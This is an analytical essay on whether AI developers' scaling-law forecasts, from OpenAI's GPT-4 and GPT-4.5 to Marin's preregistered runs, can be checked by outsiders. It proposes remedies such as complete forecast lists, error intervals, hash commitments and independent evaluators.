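In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI said it planned to "register performance predictions across various capabilities before large model training begins", and hoped this would become a common goal in the field. But it did not promise to show the forecasts to outsiders. It also used the word "registered" for its HumanEval forecasts, which it kept private until it had the results. OpenAI could therefore have done what it planned by recording its forecasts only internally.

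GPT-4.5 was the obvious first opportunity after GPT-4 for OpenAI to publish a scaling forecast. As tmychow points out in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, OpenAI released only smaller models for two years after GPT-4, then released its largest model yet in February 2025. In the system card, OpenAI (2025) presents GPT-4.5 as its next step in scaling "unsupervised learning", which here means learning to predict text, but the section on data and training contains no scaling forecast.

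OpenAI did forecast GPT-4.5's performance, according to its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Kantrowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, asked him on launch day whether the returns from scaling were diminishing. Chen answered that OpenAI was seeing the same returns as before. He said the company projects a new model's performance from all the models it has already trained, and that GPT-4.5 performed as expected, but he gave no numbers.

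Chen was in a position to know, but he was also promoting a new product. OpenAI did not publish a plot, which is a little surprising because newspapers had been reporting for months that progress from larger models was slowing, and a plot like the one for GPT-4 would have been strong evidence against those reports. OpenAI may have become more secretive by then, or the plot may have been less impressive than Chen's summary.

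OpenAI's documents for some later models contain no forecasts either. The GPT-5.4 Thinking system card describes in general terms how OpenAI filters data and uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The equivalent section for GPT-6 Astra is similar and gives no training compute or loss. The Astra launch post lists about 40 results without an earlier prediction for any of them. These documents are only a small part of what OpenAI published between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra, so a forecast could appear elsewhere, for example in the system cards for GPT-4o, the o-series, GPT-5 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

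Forecasts like GPT-4's might also have disappeared for a harmless reason. They rely on curves fitted to small runs of the first training stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Such a curve is a poor guide to the performance of a model that gets much of its ability from the next stage, post-training. Epoch AI explains that around September 2024, researchers found much better ways to use compute in post-training. It estimates that OpenAI spent around $200 million on the first stage of GPT-4.5 and $2 million on the second. With the new techniques, the same $2 million of post-training could have produced equal performance after only $20 million of first-stage training. OpenAI then used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

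As with Gemini 2.5, scores also depend on how much a model reasons, and in the Astra launch post OpenAI gives the highest score across effort levels. This makes forecasting harder, but OpenAI planned in 2023 to forecast capabilities, and it could still have registered an expected score on each benchmark, whatever method it used.

### Why published runs tend to match their forecasts

Even a developer that publishes every completed run can end up with a record that makes its scaling law look more accurate than it is. Ganguli and colleagues recommend checking for bugs when a larger model does no better than a smaller one. They list problems that often get worse with scale: numerical precision, data quality, overfitting (learning the training data too specifically) and faulty hardware. A forecast makes this check more sensitive, because developers can also investigate a model that has improved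 by less than predicted.

Developers don't have to wait for the final result to judge how a forecast is doing. Choshen and colleagues found that a model's final loss can usually be estimated about a third of the way through training. In an OpenAI video quoted in Lockwood's *GPT-4.5*, staff describe spending much of the GPT-4.5 run watching loss curves. One estimated that when something looked really bad, it turned out to be fine about half the time. The team had also done several very large trial runs beforehand to reduce the risk of failure.

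Responding to reports that GPT-4.5 had needed several attempts, Chen told Kantrowitz that OpenAI often stops a run, works out what is happening, makes any changes it wants, and restarts. He said OpenAI had done the same with GPT-4 and its reasoning models.

An example with invented numbers shows how a forecast helps a developer decide whether to look for a bug. Suppose the scaling law is right and 100 of 300 large runs have a serious bug. Runs with a bug miss their forecasts 90 percent of the time, and healthy runs miss 10 percent of the time. Of the 110 runs that miss, 90 have a bug, so a miss raises the chance of a bug from 33 percent to 82 percent. Of the 190 runs that match their forecasts, 10 have a bug, so a match lowers the chance to about 5 percent.

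The same habit makes a match weaker evidence for the law. Suppose a run has a 90 percent chance of matching its forecast if the law is right and a 20 percent chance if the law is wrong. Suppose also that after a miss, the developer changes something and tries again, with the same chances each time.

| Attempts allowed | Chance of a match if the law is right | Chance of a match if the law is wrong | Ratio |
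|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20% | 4.5 |
| 2 | 99% | 36% | 2.8 |
| 4 | Over 99.9% | 59% | 1.7 |

With one attempt, a match is 4.5 times as likely under a correct law as under a wrong one, but with four attempts it is only 1.7 times as likely. If the developer kept making changes until the run matched, the match would be no evidence for the law. Few companies could afford four complete runs at the largest scale, but restarting from a saved copy of the model costs much less. Real attempts are not independent, so the effect could be smaller or larger than in the table.

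How much a repair weakens the evidence depends on what the developer changed. If the developer fixes a numerical error that affected only the large model, it is then training that model in the same way as the small ones. This makes the comparison fair, so the repaired run is a better test of the scaling law than the broken one was.

Suppose the developer finds no bug but switches to better training data halfway through. The loss falls to the predicted value, but the prediction came from small models trained on the old data. The scaling law may have been too optimistic, with the better data making up the difference. To find out, the developer would have to retrain the small models on the new data and fit a new curve, which a company in a hurry to finish its flagship model has little reason to do.

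It can be hard to tell from outside which kind of change a developer made. In the video that Lockwood quotes, an OpenAI engineer recalls "a big performance boost" after the team fixed a few problems with GPT-4.5. He seems to have meant faster training, because he goes on to describe the estimated completion time falling from two years to something more manageable, but the phrase alone sounds like a fall in the loss. Faster training would not affect a comparison between forecast and result.

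Repairs of this kind should also skew published results, so that models beat their forecasts more often than they fall short. Developers are more likely to investigate a run that does worse than forecast than one that does better, although leaked test questions can cause the better result. Meta's forecast slightly underestimated Llama 3, which fits this pattern, but GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest HumanEval bucket. Two cases are too few to show whether the pattern holds.

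Chen's remark about GPT-4 affects how much weight to give OpenAI's published forecasts. OpenAI described that run as unprecedentedly stable, which may well be true even if the team stopped it a few times. Without a log of the restarts and changes, outsiders cannot tell how closely the finished run resembled the one OpenAI had forecast. The forecast could still have been very good, particularly if the changes were small.

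### Press accounts of disappointing runs

Some large training runs have disappointed the companies that paid for them, according to news reports. In November 2024, Bloomberg reported in a story carried by NDTV that OpenAI's next large model, known internally as Orion, had not performed as well as the company wanted. Two people familiar with the matter said it did poorly on coding questions unlike those in its training data, partly because it had too little code to train on. OpenAI declined to comment, and later released Orion as GPT-4.5.

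The same story covered two competitors. Three people said that a forthcoming version of Google's Gemini was falling short of internal expectations. Google DeepMind replied that it was pleased with its progress. One person said that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus did better on tests than the older Opus, but not by as much as it should have, given its size and cost. Anthropic declined to comment and pointed Bloomberg to a podcast in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company still planned to release the model. Amodei also called scaling laws "empirical regularities" and said he would bet on them continuing but was not certain they would.

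According to Digital Trends, The Information cited anonymous OpenAI employees in reporting that Orion's improvement over GPT-4 was "far smaller" than GPT-4's over GPT-3. In December, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had done at least two large training runs for Orion. Each run brought new problems and fell short of what researchers had hoped for, according to PYMNTS's summary, *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Model Reportedly Behind Schedule With Uncertain Future*.

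These are established outlets, and their accounts of Orion broadly agree, so they are more than rumours. But a model can disappoint people without missing a scaling forecast:

| Reported disappointment | Standard of comparison | Does it imply a missed scaling forecast? |
|---|---|---|
| Orion missed its desired performance | An internal goal | Only if the goal came from a scaling law |
| Orion improved less than GPT-4 had | The previous improvement | No |
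| A Gemini version fell below expectations | Unspecified | Unknown |
| Claude 3.5 Opus improved too little | Its size and cost | Possibly |

The comparison with GPT-4's improvement is the easiest to misread, because a scaling law predicts that improvements will shrink. According to the video Lockwood quotes, OpenAI's convention is that each whole version number represents a 100-fold increase in compute, and GPT-4.5 was meant to be a tenfold increase. On the invented curve from the first section, going from 10^23 to 10^25 FLOPs lowers the loss by 0.22, and a further tenfold increase lowers it by 0.065. An improvement less than a third as large as the previous one would therefore match the forecast.

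The account of Claude 3.5 Opus comes closest to describing a missed forecast, since it compares the model's results with what its size should have produced. But the account relies on one anonymous person, and it judges the results against the model's cost as well as its size. Anthropic may have had a precise forecast that failed, or its staff may simply have hoped for more.

GPT-4.5 raises the same difficulty. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI charged 15 to 30 times as much for it as for GPT-4o. OpenAI wrote in the system card that the model did worse than the company's reasoning models on most of the tests for dangerous capabilities. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* argues that the model's size brought no clear jump in measured capabilities, and notes that OpenAI removed the sentence "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model" from the updated card.

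Chen could still be right that GPT-4.5 matched its projections, even though another OpenAI model, o1, overtook it. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) quotes Bob McGrew, Chen's predecessor as OpenAI's chief research officer, drawing this distinction when GPT-4.5 came out. McGrew said that o1's better results on most problems showed that pre-training was no longer the best place to spend compute in 2025, but that it wasn't dead.

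In April 2025, Meta previewed Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training, and said that it already beat GPT-4.5 on several science and mathematics benchmarks. The following month, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had delayed the release because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. Both accounts could be true, but neither includes a forecast that anyone could compare with a result.

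A model's absence does not prove that a forecast failed either. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold in 2026 while it gathered more evidence that its models and safeguards were reliable. Companies may also cancel a model because it would be too expensive to run or because a smaller one outperforms it.

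Still, outsiders would expect the worst forecasting misses to be among unreleased models. In 2024, Anthropic removed references to Claude 3.5 Opus from its website, and a spokesperson told Bloomberg that this was a marketing decision to show only models that were available and benchmarked. It never released the model. That rule is sensible for a product page, but a company that applied it to forecasts would publish them only for models it chose to release.

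## What would make a scaling forecast checkable?

Outsiders can check a scaling forecast if the developer publishes it before the result is known, along with every other forecast for the same run, and then reports all the results. Marin, an open project that trains language models, already does much of this for loss. A company that wants to keep its forecasts secret until release could publish a sealed version instead, though this works only if it has to open everything it sealed.

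### Forecasts made in public

The Marin team, which began at Stanford in 2024, registers a forecast for big runs and streams each run's measurements live (Dial, 2026, *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*). Anyone who follows the stream can see a bad run as it happens, so the team can't quietly drop it.

In spring 2026 the Marin team used about 10^23 FLOPs to train a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token (here 16 billion of 129 billion). *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the team registered a loss of 2.252 before launch and that the model achieved a lower loss. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) puts the result within 1 percent of the forecast, so the final loss must have been between about 2.23 and 2.25. Dial reports that Snowball, a model trained with slightly more compute, also came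 within 1 percent of its target.

Marin's largest run is a harder test. The model has 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for any one token, and the team trained it on 18 trillion tokens. This takes about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOPs, 20 to 25 times as much as either earlier model. On September 2, 2026, Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a public forecast of the model's loss on Paloma, a standard collection of evaluation texts. The team based the forecast on runs 300 times smaller and posted it on GitHub.

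Training had begun about two weeks before the announcement and ended on November 5. The forecast was public by September 2 at the latest, about a fifth of the way through the run, whereas Choshen and colleagues needed about a third of a run to estimate its final loss. Hall wrote on September 3 that the run was matching the team's predictions. Because the forecast and the training record are both online, readers can compare the forecast with the final result without waiting for Open Athena.

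Open Athena called the forecast a lower bound on performance because the team planned to keep improving the model during the run. A final loss above the forecast would count against the scaling law. The weakness is that a loss well below it could mean either that the improvements worked or that the law was too pessimistic. The plot of the run in Dial's post helps because it marks two changes to the data mixture and two increases in the length of text the model handles at once. The team could go further by registering a new forecast at each change.

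### What researchers found in Marin's data

Before these runs, Marin trained Delphi, a suite of 88 models built to test scaling laws. According to Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the information page for one of the models, a "pre-registered" forecast came within 0.2 percent of the final loss of the largest model, which has 25 billion parameters and took 10^23 FLOPs to train. The page does not date the forecast, so it does not establish that outsiders could see it before the run. But the team released the models, the code and the data behind its plots, so other researchers can examine how well the forecasting worked.

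*Meta Models* (2026) scores the Delphi team's forecast on all seven large runs that the team kept out of the fit. Three used 10^21 FLOPs, three 10^22 and one 10^23, which is 333 times the largest budget in the fit. The average miss was 0.0182 nats, the natural-log units of loss used in the invented example.

That is less impressive than 0.2 percent. If the largest model's loss was near 2.25, as in the later forecast, 0.2 percent is about 0.005 nats. Assuming both figures use the same measure of loss, the other six runs must have missed by about 0.02 nats on average, or four times as much. The team had a good reason to highlight its longest extrapolation, but that extrapolation was also one of its best results.

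*Meta Models* also fits a plain Chinchilla formula to the small runs, which misses by 0.149 nats on average. Against that baseline, the Delphi forecast scores 0.88, where 1 is perfect. The paper's own method corrects the Chinchilla formula with a neural network designed for small tables of data, and its average miss is 0.0093 nats, half the team's. But on the largest run it misses by 0.032 nats, several times as much as the team did. Readers can see that which method looks better depends on whether one counts all seven runs or only the largest, because they have both sets of numbers.

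The same models show that an accurate loss forecast may reveal little about a benchmark score. The largest Delphi model solves 25.9 percent of the GSM8K maths problems. *Hinted Scaling Laws* finds that an ordinary S-shaped curve fitted to the smaller models' scores forecasts 12 points too low, even when the fit includes models with a tenth of the largest model's compute. With hints, the forecast came within 3 points using only models with up to a thousandth of that compute. This was a backtest, and Marin's co-founder Percy Liang co-wrote the paper. But outsiders can repeat it, because Marin released both the large model and the small ones that fail at these problems.

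Outside researchers at Open Athena recovered losses for small Llama 3 runs from the graphics file in Meta's report. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), which studies how different scaling laws can fit the same runs almost equally well, uses data from 133 of these runs. Meta used the runs to choose the model's size. The recovered data do not include the answer losses Meta used to forecast ARC Challenge, so outsiders still can't check that forecast.

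### What the developer should write down

A registered forecast needs enough detail to leave analysts no choices to make afterwards. For a benchmark, that means specifying the problems, the prompt, the metric, the number of attempts and the saved copy of the model to be tested. This can be brief. One line naming the prompting method would have been enough for a forecast of Gemini Ultra's MMLU score, and six numbers would have been enough for OpenAI's HumanEval buckets.

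The developer can also register a formula instead of a number. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) did this in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, without training any models. They collected benchmark results for 77 public models and found that three numbers per model captured about 97 percent of the variation. They then fitted curves relating such numbers to results on harder tests, including tests of models acting as agents. They registered the curves and committed to reporting how accurate the curves are on future models.

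A registered formula is hard to use selectively, because anyone can apply it to a new model and see whether it fails. But this formula requires the new model's scores on simpler benchmarks, so it can't be used alone to forecast a result before training. Ruan and colleagues suggest linking it to compute, because within each family of models the most important of the three numbers rises in nearly a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. A developer could extend that line to its planned model and then apply the formula, but this would add another source of error.

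### How wrong might the forecast be?

A forecast should also come with an error interval, since without one the developer can decide afterwards what counts as close. In the invented example, the forecast loss was 1.90. Suppose chance could have shifted the loss of each of the three fitting runs by up to 0.01. Curves with a floor that pass within 0.01 of all three runs give forecasts from 1.74 to 2.02. Publishing such a wide range would embarrass the developer, but readers would then know that a result as close as 1.91 was largely due to luck.

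Standard statistical intervals are often too narrow for scaling forecasts. In *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that, in simulated data resembling the Pythia models, 95 percent intervals covered only 61 percent of the results beyond the fitted range. Their alternative sets some runs aside, measures the fitted law's percentage error on them, and uses those errors to set the width of the interval. With a target of 90 percent, it covered 89.7 percent of the results. Real forecasts may be harder, because errors on small runs can be poor predictors of the error at 1,000 times the compute.

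A developer could protect itself with an interval so wide that it can hardly miss. Statisticians discourage this by scoring the width as well. For a 90 percent interval, a common rule is

score = width + 20 × (distance by which the result falls outside)

Lower is better. The table applies the rule to three intervals around the invented forecast.

| Interval | Score if the loss is 1.91 | Score if the loss is 1.98 |
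|---|---|---|
| 1.74 to 2.02 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 1.87 to 1.93 | 0.06 | 1.06 |
| 1.895 to 1.905 | 0.11 | 1.51 |

The narrowest interval scores worse than the middle one even when the forecast misses by only 0.01. The widest scores best after the larger miss, but its width worsens its score by 0.28 however accurate the forecast is. A developer gets the best score on average by stating its real uncertainty. One result isn't enough to tell whether it did, but if it did, about 18 of 20 results should fall inside their 90 percent intervals.

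The last entry is a naive baseline, such as the score of the developer's previous model. Recording it in advance stops the developer from picking a weaker baseline later. It also shows which benchmarks have too little room for improvement to be worth forecasting.

### Proving a date without revealing the forecast

A company may not want competitors to read its forecasts before it has released the model. It can still prove when it made them by publishing a hash, a short fingerprint of the file containing them.

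The company writes all its forecasts for a training run in one file and adds a long random string. It puts the file through a public hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into 64 characters. Before training starts, it posts those characters somewhere that lets outsiders verify the date independently, such as a newspaper or a public archive. After the run, it publishes the file, and anyone can put it through the same function. If the 64 characters match, the published file is the one the company had before training.

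The proof depends on two properties of the hash function. First, changing a single digit of the file, say from 1.90 to 1.91, produces a completely different hash, and it should be practically impossible to construct a second file with the same hash. Second, the only way to recover the file from its hash is to guess the contents and check the guess.

The random string makes it infeasible to guess the file's contents. If the file held only a predicted loss between 1.00 and 3.00, to two decimals, a competitor could hash all 201 possibilities in a fraction of a second and see which one matched. Adding a random 128-bit string multiplies the number of possibilities by about 3 × 10^38.

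A hash would also help honest researchers. The five large models in *Predict before you train* were trained after the fit, and a hash posted between the fit and the training would let readers confirm that order.

However, a hash proves only that a file existed when the hash was posted. A company could write 21 files, forecasting losses of 1.80, 1.81 and so on up to 2.00, and post a hash of each. When the run ends at 1.93, it could reveal the file that predicted 1.93 and never mention the other 20, which makes the forecast worthless even though its date is genuine. A company could do the same less deliberately by posting hashes of ten honest benchmark forecasts and revealing only the most accurate.

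A company that seals forecasts by publishing their hashes should also make public how many it has sealed. It could number the hashes in one public list, so that readers notice if one is never opened, or commit to a single file for each run. It should also set a date for opening every forecast, even if it cancels the model. Companies could still post extra hashes under other names, so readers should count only those from the company's announced list.

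The hash also doesn't show how the company arrived at its forecast. Someone might have guessed the number, or looked at the first weeks of training before hashing the file. Outsiders can rule out an early look only if they know when the run began.

### Checkers who can see the records

An evaluator with access to a company's internal records could close some of these gaps. It could compare the date of the forecast file with the start of the run, confirm that the curve came from the small runs, and read the log of restarts and repairs. It could then publish the number of forecasts, the typical error and the largest miss without revealing the model's size or training method. Access for safety testing would not be enough, because an evaluator can test a finished model thoroughly without seeing its forecast. The access agreement would have to cover training records and let the evaluator publish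 bad results.

Regulators already receive some of the relevant information. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must generally record the training compute in technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. They must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will pass 10^25 FLOPs. The Act does not require them to publish the compute, and its list of required documentation does not include a predicted loss or score. A developer could attach a hash of its forecasts to the notification, which would give the forecasts an official date with little extra work.

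### Secrecy, cost and other objections

The strongest argument against publishing everything, as Marin does, is trade secrecy. That argument is much weaker against the individual remedies, because most of them reveal little a competitor could use.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What a competitor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Complete list of forecasts | Showing only the best one | Which abilities the developer measures |
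| Fixed prompt, metric and saved copy | Choosing the analysis after the result | How the developer tests its models |
| Error interval | Deciding afterwards what counts as close | How far the developer trusts its method |
| Naive guess | Making an easy forecast look hard | Almost nothing |
| Hash before training | Backdating a forecast | That a run is planned |
| Opening every file by a set date | Hiding misses | Where the developer's models fell short |

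A company could still object to opening a file that contains private benchmarks or shows what an unreleased model can do. In those cases, it could let an evaluator open the file and publish only the forecast errors. Readers would have to trust the evaluator, but that is better than trusting the company alone.

The remedies also cost little compared with the target run. Most of the expense is in the small runs, which a developer that forecasts for its own purposes has already paid for. The Marin Community describes the Delphi forecast as using 300 times less compute than the target, but that figure counts only the largest fitting run. Three runs of that size add up to about 0.9 percent of the target's compute, and the fit used 81 runs of various sizes. A small laboratory might not be able to afford that many runs, but it could register whatever forecast it makes.

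A public recipe for predictable scaling helps anyone who wants to train a powerful model, which may worry some people. This concern applies to Marin, which publishes its architecture, code and learning rate formula, but a developer could avoid it by publishing only a table of predicted and actual scores. Outsiders could then check the developer's record of success but not the method itself, because they couldn't repeat the small runs.

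A public forecast can also influence which model a developer builds. Dial writes that registering a forecast is meaningful only if the team launches an architecture it trusts to scale predictably. The team stayed close to designs it had already tested, mainly because it had a deadline and could not risk a failed run. A company competing to build the best model might not accept that restriction, but it could register a wide interval for an untested design. Missing that interval would do the company little harm if readers knew the design was new.

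It is harder to stop a company from withholding an embarrassing forecast, because hashing a forecast doesn't oblige the company to open it. Readers can at least count unopened forecasts as misses. If a company numbers 12 sealed forecasts and opens ten, and nine of those have outcomes inside their intervals, it will be tempted to advertise a success rate of 90 percent. Readers should put the rate at 75 percent until the company opens the other two.
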